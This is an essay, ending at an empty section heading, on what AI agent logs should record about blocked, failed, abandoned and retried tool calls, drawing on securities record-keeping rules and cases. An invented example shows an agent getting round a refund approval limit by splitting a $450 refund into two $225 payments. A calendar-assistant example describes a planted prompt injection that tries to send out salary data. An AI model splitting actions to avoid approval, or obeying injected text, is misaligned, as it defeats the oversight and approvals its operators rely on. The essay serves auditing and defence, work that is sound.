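# What AI agent logs must record about blocked, abandoned and repeated actions

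## How an agent proposes, checks and carries out an action

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions and ordinary software to carry them out. Firms use agents to write and run code, search databases, answer customers and move money. Like most business software, agents write logs as they run. A log is a series of dated entries, usually one per event. Auditors, investigators and customers with a complaint depend on logs to find out what happened.

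Many of an agent's intended actions never take effect. A rule or a person may block the action, it may end in an error, or the agent may abandon it partway. The agent may then try the same action again or a different version of it. Whether a log records any of this depends on which part of the system writes the log and when.

### The parts of the system

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To act, the model writes a tool call, a request to run a named tool with given arguments. A tool is any function that outside software offers to the model, such as "send e-mail" or "issue refund". Each Claude tool call contains a unique identifier, the tool's name and the input. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the identifier later matches the result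 to the call.

The harness is the software around the model that receives these calls and acts on them. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a cycle in which the harness passes a request to the model, runs any tool calls the model returns, gives the model the results, and repeats until the task is finished. For example, Claude Code, a programming product, is a harness and Claude is the model inside it, according to the product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

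Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that "agent harness" has no settled definition and propose eight components. One of them, the permission model, sorts actions into those that run automatically, those that need approval and those that the rules prohibit. Their example is a research agent that searches and reads web pages freely but needs the user's approval to sign in, upload a file or submit a form.

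The policy check applies such rules to decide whether a tool call may run, must be refused or needs a person's approval. In the system that Shaw tested in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a separate service runs the check and returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL. An instruction in the model's prompt does not count as a check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model only proposes actions, and that an independent control has to be able to refuse them. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where prompts shape what the model attempts and the harness enforces what it may do.

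The word "agent" is slightly awkward here, because the harness is part of the agent but also contains the rules that stop it. The log should show whether the model's own output dropped an action or something else stopped it, such as a rule inside the harness.

The transcript is the running text of the model's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, whereas a log can belong to any component. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can export a log entry for each prompt, request to the model, request error and tool result. One refund might therefore appear in the agent's transcript, in the policy check's log and in the log of a payment company that doesn't know an agent was involved, and these records can disagree. The transcript itself has more than one version, because when a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary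 before the next request.

### One tool call, step by step

The model usually begins with a reasoning trace, text in which it works out what to do before it acts or answers. An action can end at this stage, because the model may write out a plan in full detail, find a fault in it and move on to something else. No call has been made, so the policy check has nothing to check, and neither the approver nor the tool's owner sees the plan. The model's provider sees the text, and so does the firm running the agent if its harness receives and stores it.

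The way a rule is written can keep an agent from proposing an action at all. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes the tool from the model's view, so there are no refused calls to count. A narrower rule, such as one against deletion commands, leaves the tool in view and blocks matching calls, which may produce dozens of refusals.

Next the model writes the call and the harness reads it. The reply may break off halfway, name a tool that does not exist or contain arguments that the harness cannot parse. Joshi lists thirteen ways a tool call can end, only one of which is plain success. If the call is malformed, the harness reports to the model that nothing ran and why. If a connection fails and the harness requests the whole reply again, it discards any calls in the first reply and reports this to the model, but the person watching sees the entry vanish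 from the screen, leaving "no trace" according to the table. A discarded call may still have run, because many harnesses start simple reads before the reply is complete. Joshi describes a fault in which the harness reports "not run" to the model for a read that did run.

A well-formed call goes to the policy check. In Claude Code, Anthropic describes up to six stages:

1. hooks, which are small programs that the firm running the agent can supply
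2. rules that deny
3. rules that require confirmation
4. the current permission mode
5. rules that allow
6. a function in the firm's own application, which decides whatever remains

If either of the first two stages denies a call, the process stops there and the firm's function does not run. The function also does not run when an earlier stage approves a call, and Anthropic warns that any checks a firm puts in it are then "silently bypassed". A firm that keeps its log at the last stage therefore misses many refusals and approvals, all of which the harness handles. When a call is refused, the model receives the text of the refusal, but the tool's owner sees nothing because no request has gone out.

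That holds only where the check sits between the model and the tool. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places for it, from a guard right beside the model to the remote service that owns the data. A check near the model has more information about the task but is less able to stop a call that takes another route. A check at the remote service is hard to bypass, but the service can often tell only whose credentials came with the request. If the remote service refuses the call, the reason may be in another company's records, and the harness has only an error message.

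Their worked example shows how a refused call can serve as evidence. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to send salary information to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then to send the e-mail, and the check refuses both calls. Neither the personnel system nor the mail system receives a request, so no salary data moves. To find out later whether the planted text influenced the agent, someone would have to look at the two refusals or the transcript.

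The check can also fail to return a decision. In Shaw's system, the software that requests the decision waits two seconds. If none arrives, it either blocks the call or lets it run and records that no decision covered it, depending on how the firm has configured that agent's role.

If the check requires approval, the harness asks a person to approve the call. That person may refuse, but they may also never reply, press Stop or close the window, none of which is a refusal. Joshi therefore treats an unanswered request as a separate ending and has the harness tell the model that it may ask again. Of five harnesses whose behaviour on this point was visible in Joshi's testing, four wait indefinitely for an answer. For agents working unattended, with no one to ask, Claude Code has a mode that denies every call that would need a person's approval. According to Anthropic's monitoring reference, Claude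 Code logs the source of each permission decision, which distinguishes a user's rejection, a user's abort and a configured rule.

The approval prompt determines what the approver can see. Surapani and colleagues think "Allow this action?" is close to useless. They would have the prompt show the operation, its destination, its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request.

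Then the tool runs, and from this point the tool's owner can see the action. The tool may return an error, or the sandbox may block it by limiting which files, networks and programs a command can reach. Gertler and colleagues treat the sandbox and the permission model as separate because either can fail while the other still works. The sandbox can block a command that has passed the policy check, and the resulting message may be "operation not permitted", which looks like an ordinary system fault.

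At this stage, the harness's reports no longer reliably show whether an action took effect. In one of Joshi's tests, a command was given a three-second limit. The harness reported a timeout, but the command kept running and finished its work. In all three runs of another test, an interruption during a thirty-second command produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command completed anyway. These results show that a log entry reading "timed out" or "aborted" is weak evidence that an action had no effect. They come from a single harness, tested by the person who built it, so they don't show how common the fault is elsewhere.

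Finally, the tool returns its result, and the harness adds it to the transcript under the call's identifier. If the connection drops or the harness crashes before that, the action may be complete on the tool owner's side without the agent having received the result. Joshi proposes logging a call before the tool starts if the call changes something outside the harness. After a crash, the harness can tell the model that the outcome is unknown and that the model must check it before repeating the call.

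Some tools do not follow this route. Anthropic explains that it runs web search and code execution for Claude on its own servers, and that the firm that deployed the agent usually sees those calls only after they have finished. By then, the firm's own check cannot stop them. For tools that do pass through the harness, firms can already record each stage separately. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, Claude Code signals distinct events before a tool runs, when a call needs permission, when its automatic mode denies a call, after a call succeeds and after a call fails.

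### Names for what did not go through

A proposed action is one that the agent has put in a definite form that could be carried out, whether or not it then was. The other terms build on it:

- A blocked action is a proposed action that something other than the agent stopped, whether a rule, a filter, a person or a remote system.
- A failed action is one that the check allowed and the harness attempted, but that ended in an error.
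- An abandoned action is one that the agent planned, proposed or began and then dropped of its own accord. If the agent puts a different action in its place, that is a self-correction, and so is reversing an action it had already completed.
- A retry is a further attempt at the same goal after a block, a failure or a missing answer. In a modified retry, the agent has changed the action after a block or a failure.

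Some actions are hard to classify. A sandbox refusal is a block by these definitions, though it looks like a failure when it is returned. A call that gets no answer counts as neither failed nor completed until someone asks the tool's owner what happened.

### An invented example: the $450 refund

The following episode is invented. It expands on an example from Shaw, in which an agent issues a $450 refund and a database crash then erases the record of the decision.

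A shop owes a customer $450 for a returned order. The shop's support agent can issue refunds through a payment company, and the shop's policy check requires a person's approval for any refund above $400.

1. In its reasoning trace the agent drafts a refund of $4,500. It compares the figure with the order, finds the error and drops the draft. This is an abandoned action, and the correct figure that replaces it makes it a self-correction. No tool call has left the model.
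2. The agent proposes a refund of $450. The policy check blocks it, because the amount is above $400 and nobody has approved it.
3. The agent proposes two refunds of $225 instead. This is a modified retry. Each amount is under the limit, and the check allows both.
4. The payment company confirms the first $225. The second request gets no answer.
5. The agent sends the second request again, unchanged, and this time a confirmation arrives. This is a plain retry.

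The customer now has either $450 or $675, depending on whether the payment company had already carried out the unanswered request and whether it recognised the second request as a repeat.

We also don't know why the agent split the refund. It may have read $400 as a limit on single payments and split the refund to pay the customer what the shop owed. Or it may have worked out that two smaller refunds would not need approval. The wording of the refusal may have contributed. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, but lists whether models actually retry a refused action in another form as an open question.

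Suppose the shop's log records only the refunds that the payment company confirmed to the agent. The log then contains entries for two $225 refunds to a customer with a valid claim, each within the limit.

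## What trading regulators require about orders that never trade

Securities regulators once had much the same problem with trading records as the shop would have with its refund log. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, relied partly on broker records that listed completed trades but no orders or quotes. The exchanges' own systems recorded orders, but each covered only part of the market, and their scope and format differed. According to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that adopted a new rule on these records, such gaps and differences made it impractical to follow one order from start to finish.

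US and EU rules now require records of many orders that never trade. These rules are a useful model for agent logs because they are precise and investigators have relied on such records in cases. But they are least clear about orders that a firm's own software stops.

### The life of an order

An order starts when a client instructs a broker, or when a person or algorithm at a trading firm decides to trade on the firm's own behalf. The order goes into the firm's order management system, where pre-trade controls check it against limits on price, size and value, much as a policy check tests an agent's tool call. If the order passes, the firm may hand it to an execution algorithm, which splits it into smaller orders spread over the day. The firm then routes each order to an exchange or another broker.

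The exchange can reject an order on arrival, for example because it is too large. Otherwise the order joins the order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell, and waits for a match. While it waits, the firm or the exchange can change or cancel it. It may also expire, or trade in part or in full. One order can go through several of these events. For example, half of it might trade before the firm changes the price and later cancels the rest. A single final status would leave out most of that history, so regulators require a record of each event.

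### What the US and EU rules require

SEC Rule 613 requires US exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders in US shares and listed options. It covers each order from creation through routing, modification, cancellation or execution. For each event, the record must include the date and time, the reporting firm, the customer and the order's material terms. If someone modifies the order, the record must give the new terms and the remaining size. It must also identify who instructed any modification or cancellation.

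The SEC relaxed two of its proposals before adopting the rule. It had wanted every order to carry one identifier for its whole life, but the final rule lets the central database use any method that accurately links all of an order's events. The SEC had also wanted firms to report in real time, but the final rule gives them until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Firms must still record each event as it happens. They must also synchronise their clocks to official US time, since otherwise a cancellation at one firm could appear to come before the order it cancelled at another. There have since been disputes over the audit trail's cost and privacy, and the SEC has cut parts of it back.

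The main EU requirement is in Article 25 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR). The version published by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, requires investment firms to keep data for five years on all orders and transactions "which they have carried out". Trading venues (exchanges and similar markets) must keep data for at least five years on all orders advertised through their systems. An amended Article 25 will apply once the Commission's revised technical rules take effect.

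The current technical rules for venues are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017). It gives two reasons for keeping the full history of an order. Authorities need to investigate attempted market abuse as well as the completed kind, and changes during an order's life can help to reveal manipulation. The regulation has thirteen event codes, and most of those for orders that fail to trade have a rough counterpart among agents:

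| Event in the venue's record | Nearest event for an agent |
|---|---|
| The venue rejects the order | A remote system refuses a tool call |
| The firm changes its order | The agent corrects an action it has begun |
| The venue's software or staff change the order (two codes) | A filter or a person edits the action |
| The firm cancels its order | The agent abandons an action |
| The venue cancels the order | Something other than the agent stops an action already under way |
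| The order expires | A request for approval lapses without an answer |
| The order trades in part | The action takes effect in part |

The codes distinguish a firm's own cancellation from one by the venue, much as an agent log should distinguish abandoned from blocked actions.

Every order has an identification code, including orders rejected for any reason. A status field shows whether an order can currently trade or is inactive or suspended, and another field records trading halts and suspensions. The venue must also identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for the execution. It numbers events in sequence so that investigators can tell which of two events with the same timestamp came first. All timestamps come from the clock of the matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers, except those for rejections, presumably because a venue can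 reject an order before the engine receives it.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) also requires firms that trade at high frequency to keep two linked sets of records for five years. One set describes "every initial decision to deal" and every incoming client order, including the person or algorithm that made the decision and the exact time. The other describes what the firm sent out and when, every message that came back, and every later change, cancellation or rejection. An investigator can therefore compare what the firm decided with what it submitted.

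### Orders that a firm's own controls stop

A blocked agent action is most like an order that a firm's own pre-trade controls stop before it leaves the firm. Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to have such controls, including automatic blocks on orders outside set price limits or above a maximum value. A firm may override a block only in exceptional circumstances and for that trade only, after its risk managers verify the decision and a designated person authorises it. Someone has to know about the block to follow this procedure, but the article that sets it out does not mention keeping a record of the block.

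The article on record-keeping can be read to exclude or include orders that a firm's own control blocks. It applies to "each submitted order", and the five years run from the date of submission. A firm never submits an order that its control has blocked, so this wording creates no duty to record it. But the table listing the record's contents refers to every initial decision to deal, and it requires the code that identified the order before the firm processed and submitted it. A blocked order might therefore count, since the firm had already decided to deal. The narrower reading looks stronger to a lay reader, because a table that sets the format of a record is an odd place to create a duty to keep one. MiFIR gives the broader reading little support, because a firm has hardly "carried out" an order that it blocked.

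The rules are clearer when a client trades through a broker's connection to the exchange. The broker must record data on the orders its clients submit, the alerts from its own monitoring and any changes to its filters. This seems to cover client orders that the broker blocks, because the client has already submitted them to the broker.

The CAT NMS Plan's official audit trail guidance, *Are Industry Members required to report to the CAT the routing of an order*, explains that a US firm has to report each route it sends, even one that the receiving firm or exchange rejects. When a firm stops an order itself, there is no route to report. The SEC's list of events includes receiving and originating an order, so a client's order may already have an entry before the broker blocks it, but the list has no event for the block. Neither this list nor the EU article clearly requires a firm to record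 that its own control stopped an order, or why.

The rules also have to separate orders from indications. Under the CAT NMS Plan guidance, firms do not report indications of interest, requests for quotes or other non-firm expressions of interest. EU venues do keep some of these. Regulation 2017/580 has a code for indicative quotes, which traders can see but cannot trade against.

A firm order is fairly similar to a proposed action, such as the blocked call for $450 in the refund example. The $4,500 draft in the reasoning trace is more like an order that a trader considers but never enters, and none of these rules requires traders to record orders they only considered.

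### A pattern in cancelled orders: United States v. Coscia

In 2011 Michael Coscia used two computer programs to trade commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods at a later date. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud and of spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. He was sentenced to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), which explains how the programs worked.

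In one round of copper trading, Coscia placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price. He then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The large orders made demand seem to be rising, and his five contracts sold. He then did the reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 along with orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and then at 32765. The price fell, the small order traded, and he cancelled the large orders at once. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks, Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

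Hardly any of his large orders traded. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. On the Intercontinental Exchange, about 52% of 6,782 small orders were filled (roughly 3,500), compared with 0.5% of 24,814 large ones (roughly 120). A record of trades alone would therefore have shown mostly small orders and left out nearly all of the orders that moved the price.

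Cancelling orders is normal, and Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of theirs. The court replied that the offence depends on what the trader intends when placing the order. A spoofer never means the order to trade, whereas legitimate traders cancel because of something that happens later. To infer Coscia's intent, the court compared him with other traders. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other participants ranged from 0.91 to 2.64. The court could make these comparisons only because there were records of other traders' unfilled orders as well as his.

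Besides the order records, the court had the programmer's testimony that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". It also had evidence that the programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, when one of them began to trade, or when the small orders had traded in full. The court relied on all of this evidence together, so we can't tell whether the order records alone would have been enough to convict him.

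### An order that was mostly blocked: Citigroup in May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what became of the basket:

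| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The remaining orders stayed free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

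Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. That was about 0.3% of the basket but 24 times the intended sale. By then, 283 of the 284 orders that reached the algorithm had traded in part. So most of them had traded, been suspended and been cancelled within about fourteen minutes.

The trader could have stopped the whole basket at the start. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large financial firms, reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The trader overrode the rest, which were soft blocks, with one click.

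A log entry that recorded only "user overrode warnings" would make the override look more reckless than it was. A data feed was down, so the field the trader checked for the basket's total value showed minus 58 million, which matched what the trader expected. The warning that the total value could not be found was at the bottom of the list. But other fields showed the correct total, as did a final confirmation box, which gave about $196 billion. To judge the override fairly, an investigator needs to know what was on the screen. The same is true when a person approves an agent's tool call.

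The case also shows that recording blocks and suspensions is not enough to prevent harm. One team did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and another team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader was the first to notice the mistake, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Both criticised the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket, a control that Citigroup's New York desk had had since 2013.

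An earlier loss at the same firm looks even more like the refund example. In May 2018, the PRA reports, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw that the purchase had been rejected and split it into two smaller orders, but only the first, for 2,000,000 shares, reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. They did not see the rejected sale until afterwards, and Citigroup's monitoring tool had not linked it to the purchase. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million.

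Citigroup's staff split an order to get it under a limit, as the shop's agent did with a refund, and nobody treated the split order as evasion. The exchange's limit applied to each order, so splitting was a normal way to comply. The shop's limit may have been meant to apply to the whole refund. A log that links the attempts shows that the agent split the refund, but judging whether that was wrong still requires knowing the rule's purpose.

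### How well the reasoning applies to agents

The case for treating AI agents like traders has three premises. The first is that an attempt can be wrong, or a warning sign, even if nothing comes of it. The second is that an actor's purpose becomes clear only when many uncompleted acts are viewed together. The third is that these acts have to be recorded when they happen.

The trading cases support the premise about attempts. Spoofing is an offence whether or not the order trades. Citigroup sold 24 times the intended amount, but the basket was more than 7,600 times too large. The blocked part was the better guide to how badly the firm's controls needed fixing. The calendar assistant's refused attempt to look up salaries is a similar warning.

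I think an agent's blocked action can serve as a warning even if the agent intends nothing. The law ascribes intent to traders, and Coscia's orders were criminal only because of his intent, whereas an agent is not a defendant and people disagree about whether it intends anything. But the FCA accepted that Citigroup's order was a mistake and still penalised the firm for its weak controls. EU order records identify the algorithm responsible for a decision without implying that it has a mind. Coscia's programs had no intent of their own either, and the court looked at how they were built to work out what he wanted. An agent's blocked actions could likewise be evidence about the people who instructed or configured it. These examples don't establish that an agent's attempt is wrong in itself.

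The premise about purpose is too strong. Coscia's cancellations, taken together, were evidence of what he wanted, but the programmer's testimony and the design of the programs were more direct evidence. Investigators of an agent may have its instructions and reasoning trace, although the trace may not give the real cause of an action.

Patterns are also harder to measure for agents. Every exchange order has a price, a quantity and a side of the market, so it is easy to calculate what share of orders trade. Tool calls have a common format, but their contents vary so much that a single completion rate for e-mails, refunds and file deletions would mean little. A firm can partly solve this by comparing similar actions, for example by counting how often its agents split a refund after a refusal and how often they do so when nothing has been refused. It could infer little about an agent's reasons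 from one split refund, but much more from hundreds of splits that occur only after refusals. For one-off tasks, there may be no similar actions to compare.

The premise about timing is the best supported. Nobody could reconstruct from memory a round of trading that lasted two-thirds of a second, or the wrong number that appeared on a screen because a data feed was missing. An agent's actions are hard to reconstruct too, because the model may respond differently when someone reruns the same prompt, the firm may have changed its rules since, and the harness may have replaced part of the transcript with a summary. The SEC's rule requires firms to record events at once but lets them report the next day, so firms can keep immediate records without the heavy burden of sending each one to someone immediately.

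The most serious objection is that an exchange is separate from the firms that send it orders. It receives those orders as standard messages and keeps its own record of them, which the firms cannot edit. An agent's proposed action may never leave its operator's systems. If the operator's policy check blocks the action, no outsider has a copy, and the operator can choose not to record it.

The Citigroup investigations also depended on what happened inside the firm. The $444 billion basket, the hard blocks and the 711 warnings were not visible to the market, yet the regulators could describe them in detail. Operators can also partly separate the agent from its records by running the policy check as its own service, as in the system Shaw tested, with a log that the agent cannot change. As another safeguard, Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with the records of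 exchanges, brokers and other partners. An operator could do the same with the companies whose tools its agent calls.

But reconciliation works only for actions that reached the other company. If the operator's own check refused a call, there is no outside record to compare it with. The trading rules are also least clear about these calls. They are a direct precedent for recording actions that a remote system refuses, or that the agent changes or cancels after sending them. The reasons behind the rules also apply to actions blocked in-house, but the rules themselves give much less support for recording those actions. For drafts that an agent drops before making any tool call, the nearest precedent is the EU's phrase about every initial decision to deal, and even that applies only if someone had made a decision.

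## Actions that were proposed and blocked

The only evidence of the shop's refused $450 refund is what the shop's own software records. Makers of agents and cloud platforms now publish their own formats for logging such refusals. The formats differ widely, and several omit information an investigator would want.

### What counts as blocked

An action is blocked when the agent proposes it in a specific form, usually a tool call, and something other than the agent stops it before it takes effect.

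An action is blocked, rather than failed, when a person or a rule decides against it. A refund is blocked if the payment company replies "this account may not issue refunds", but it fails if the company's server crashes. Logs often mix the two. SecureAuth sells a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and the tools they call, and its *Audit log* records a blocked call as a tool error of the type "blocked_by_policy". Anyone who counts tool errors without filtering by type will therefore count refusals along with crashes. In Claude Code's log, a fault can look like a refusal. If the request for approval itself breaks, for example because the firm's software returns an invalid answer, the log gives the source of the decision as "config", according to Anthropic, which is also the label for a refusal under a configured rule. Versions before 2.1.216 attributed such faults to the user.

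A model can also refuse in words. If someone asks the shop's agent to refund a stranger's card and the model replies that it won't, there is no tool call, so there is nothing to block. The refusal belongs in the transcript and should not appear in a log of policy decisions.

Refusals from the model's provider are harder to classify. By the definition above, such a refusal is a blocked action only if the model had already written a definite call. Otherwise the provider stopped some text, and nobody knows what action would have followed. Claude Code logs these refusals as a separate event. They arrive as part of a successful reply, so a firm that watches only for errors will miss them.

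### Decision and effective decision

Firms often try out a new rule before enforcing it. In this observation mode, the policy check evaluates each call but lets it run. If a call breaks the rule, the decision is "deny" but the effective decision, meaning what the system did, is "allow". A log that records only the decision would make it look as if the call had been blocked.

AgentCore, the agent platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has two such modes, both named LOG_ONLY. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a policy engine computes a decision and a gateway acts on it. If the whole engine is set to LOG_ONLY, the gateway ignores every decision, so the records can show a denial for a call that ran. If a single policy is set to LOG_ONLY, the engine leaves that policy out of its decision. The engine may then return "allow" and report separately that the policy would have changed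 the result.

Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tested the engine-wide setting on a preview version of the service. The policy limited refunds to $1,000, and Kanno's script requested one of $500 and one of $2,000. Both calls succeeded. Their entries in the application log looked alike apart from the amount, and both ended with "Successfully processed request". The denial of the larger refund appeared only in the trace, a timed record of the steps in one request rather than the model's reasoning. An auditor would need the trace to know that the $2,000 refund broke a rule, but might conclude from the word DENY alone that the refund never happened.

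AI Agent Assembly, a policy system for agents, marks such entries more clearly by recording a "dry_run: true" flag, the rule that matched and the reason the call would have been refused. According to its documentation, observation mode also lets calls go ahead without the human approval they would normally need, and sends out data that a filter would normally remove.

An action can also be denied now and carried out later. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a specification for gateways between agents and business applications. In its sample log entry, an agent has asked to delete a transaction permanently and immediately. The entry's status is "denied" because immediate execution is switched off, but the gateway has also created a draft that a person can approve, so the transaction could still be deleted. The effective decision therefore needs a third value, "held",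 and an identifier that links the entry to the eventual outcome.

### Where a block can happen and who holds the evidence

If the model's provider stops a request, the provider has most of the evidence. Claude Code's log entry for such a refusal records the model and the attempt number. With an extra setting, it can also record one of four categories, such as "cyber" or "bio". It shows whether the provider sent an explanation, but not the explanation itself. The provider may have retried the request on a different model, in which case the user never saw the first refusal.

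Among harnesses, Claude Code logs each permission decision as "accept" or "reject", but the recorded source can be ambiguous. The label "config" can mean a project setting, a personal rule, a company-wide policy, the current permission mode or permission given earlier in the session, and Anthropic confirms that the entry does not show which one applied. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, logs whether a call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Codex exports these entries only if someone turns export on, so a firm's security team may have no copy of them.

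A gateway's operator has evidence about every agent that connects through it. But calls that a harness refuses never reach the gateway, so a badly behaved agent can look well behaved in the gateway's log.

A network block usually comes after the policy check has approved the action. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a proxy that lets Codex reach expected websites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A command can therefore pass the policy check, start running and then have its connection blocked. The harness logs an approved command, while the proxy logs a denial. Unless the two entries share an identifier, someone has to match them by time. mcgrew-oai (2026), a contributor to the Codex code, lists four fields that describe each network decision: scope, decision, source and reason. Recording only one of these fields would mislead in some cases,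 because some entries combine the decision "allow" with the reason "not_allowed", which the contributor describes as an override.

If the remote service refuses an action, that service has the clearest evidence of the refusal. Claude Code logs the permission decision as "accept" and the result as unsuccessful, with a broad error type. The full error message, which may be the only sign in the log that the service refused, appears only if the firm has turned on detailed logging.

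When a person is asked to approve a call, the software that displayed the request holds the evidence of their response. Claude Code labels rejections and dismissed prompts separately, which is useful because only someone who chose "No" decided against the action. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. One type covers a person's approvals and rejections, but none is named for a call that a rule blocked, and it is unclear where such a call would appear.

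### What the record should contain

Here is what a sufficient entry for the shop's blocked refund might look like. The details are invented, like the episode itself.

| Field | Entry for the $450 refund | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and call identifier | 14:02:07, call 3 | Linking the refusal to the transcript and to other logs |
| Proposed arguments | Order 118, $450, original card | Showing what the agent tried to do |
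| Rule matched | Refunds above $400 need approval | Finding the rule that stopped the call |
| Policy version | Version 12 | Checking the refusal against the rules in force that day |
| Reason code | approval_required | Counting and comparing refusals |
| Approver | None; the system asked nobody | Separating a person's decision from a rule's |
| Decision and effective decision | Deny; deny | Showing whether the refusal took effect |
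| Message to the agent | "Refund denied" | Interpreting what the agent did next |

The software should log the decision to block an action as soon as the check makes it, before the agent receives the refusal. Otherwise the agent may start its next attempt before the first is recorded. This decision record is separate from the outcome record, which describes what happened next. A blocked call may have no outcome record. Claude Code, for example, logs no tool result for a rejected call. A missing result could also mean that the harness crashed, so only the decision record shows that the call was refused.

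Existing formats omit the **arguments** of a blocked call more often than any other field. Claude Code leaves them out of its entry for a rejected call by default. With detailed logging on, it includes the full text of a rejected shell command. But for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside software, Anthropic's list of fields for this entry includes only the server and tool names. If the shop's refund tool worked this way, the entry would show a rejected refund with no amount. The firm could still get the amount from its own hook, or from the model's full replies if it exports them.

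OpenPort has a similar gap. Its gateway creates a draft with the full arguments when it holds a call for approval, but creates no draft when it refuses a call outright. Zhu and colleagues also advise against putting full arguments in audit entries, so the calls that most clearly break the rules, such as the calendar assistant's refused attempt to look up salaries, may leave the least detailed records. They do allow more detail in separate operational logs, where a firm could keep the arguments with tighter access controls.

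A firm that doesn't want to store the arguments can store a hash, a short code computed from them. OpenPort uses one for previews of risky actions:

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

Here t is the tool, x is its arguments and I(t, x) is a summary of the expected impact. C puts all three in a standard form, so that the order of the arguments does not change the result, and H is the hash function. Someone who has the original details can confirm that they match h, but the details cannot be read from h itself.

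Logging a hash of a call's arguments works well for proving that the action that ran was the one previewed. It is less useful for a blocked call that isn't stored elsewhere. The hashes of a $450 refund and a $225 refund look unrelated, so a reader couldn't tell from them that the agent had halved the amount. Hashing also gives weak privacy when the arguments are predictable, because someone can hash likely values until one matches.

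**Rule and policy version.** Some refusals have no matching rule. AgentCore denies any call that no policy permits, and in Kanno's trace the list of policies behind the denial is empty. An empty field could also mean lost data, so the log should state explicitly that no rule permitted the call. SecureAuth's entries give the policy's identifier, name and description, so the policy can still be identified if someone later edits or renames it. The gateway logs changes to policies separately, with the details of the rule. Zhu and colleagues recommend saving a snapshot of the relevant policy settings with each draft. Without such a record, the refusal of $450 would look like a malfunction if the shop raised its limit to $500 next month.

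A **reason code** usually gives only one reason for a block. OpenPort checks the credential, the network address, the request rate, the agent's permissions, the detailed policy and the customer boundary, in that order, and the code comes from the first check that fails. An entry reading "rate_limited" therefore doesn't show that the agent had permission for the action, because OpenPort may have stopped before checking permissions.

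**Approver.** The label for a human decision can be misleading too. In an interactive Claude Code session, "user_reject" means a person has just chosen "No". In unattended sessions, it can also mean the call matched a refusal rule in someone's personal settings, perhaps one saved months earlier. Codex can use an automated reviewer instead of a person for some approvals. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) gave those approvals their own label in the Codex log so they don't look like a user's. OpenPort has separate fields for the identity under which the agent acted and the person who approved the action.

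**Message to the agent.** The message the agent receives may rightly differ from the internal reason. OpenPort prohibits secrets and internal identifiers in the codes sent to agents, since an attacker could use them to learn about the system. But the message affects what a well-behaved agent should do next. OpenPort advises waiting after "rate_limited" and involving a person after "policy_denied". If the shop's agent received only "Refund denied", its two smaller refunds look more like a misunderstanding than they would if the message had said that any customer refund above $400 needed approval.

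General guidance on agent logs covers much less than this. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests seven fields, including the "decision rationale" and the outcome, but not the rule, the policy version or the approver. A firm could record all three under the rationale, but it could also fill that field with the agent's own explanation, which can't establish which rule applied.

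### Commands that partly ran and approvals with changes

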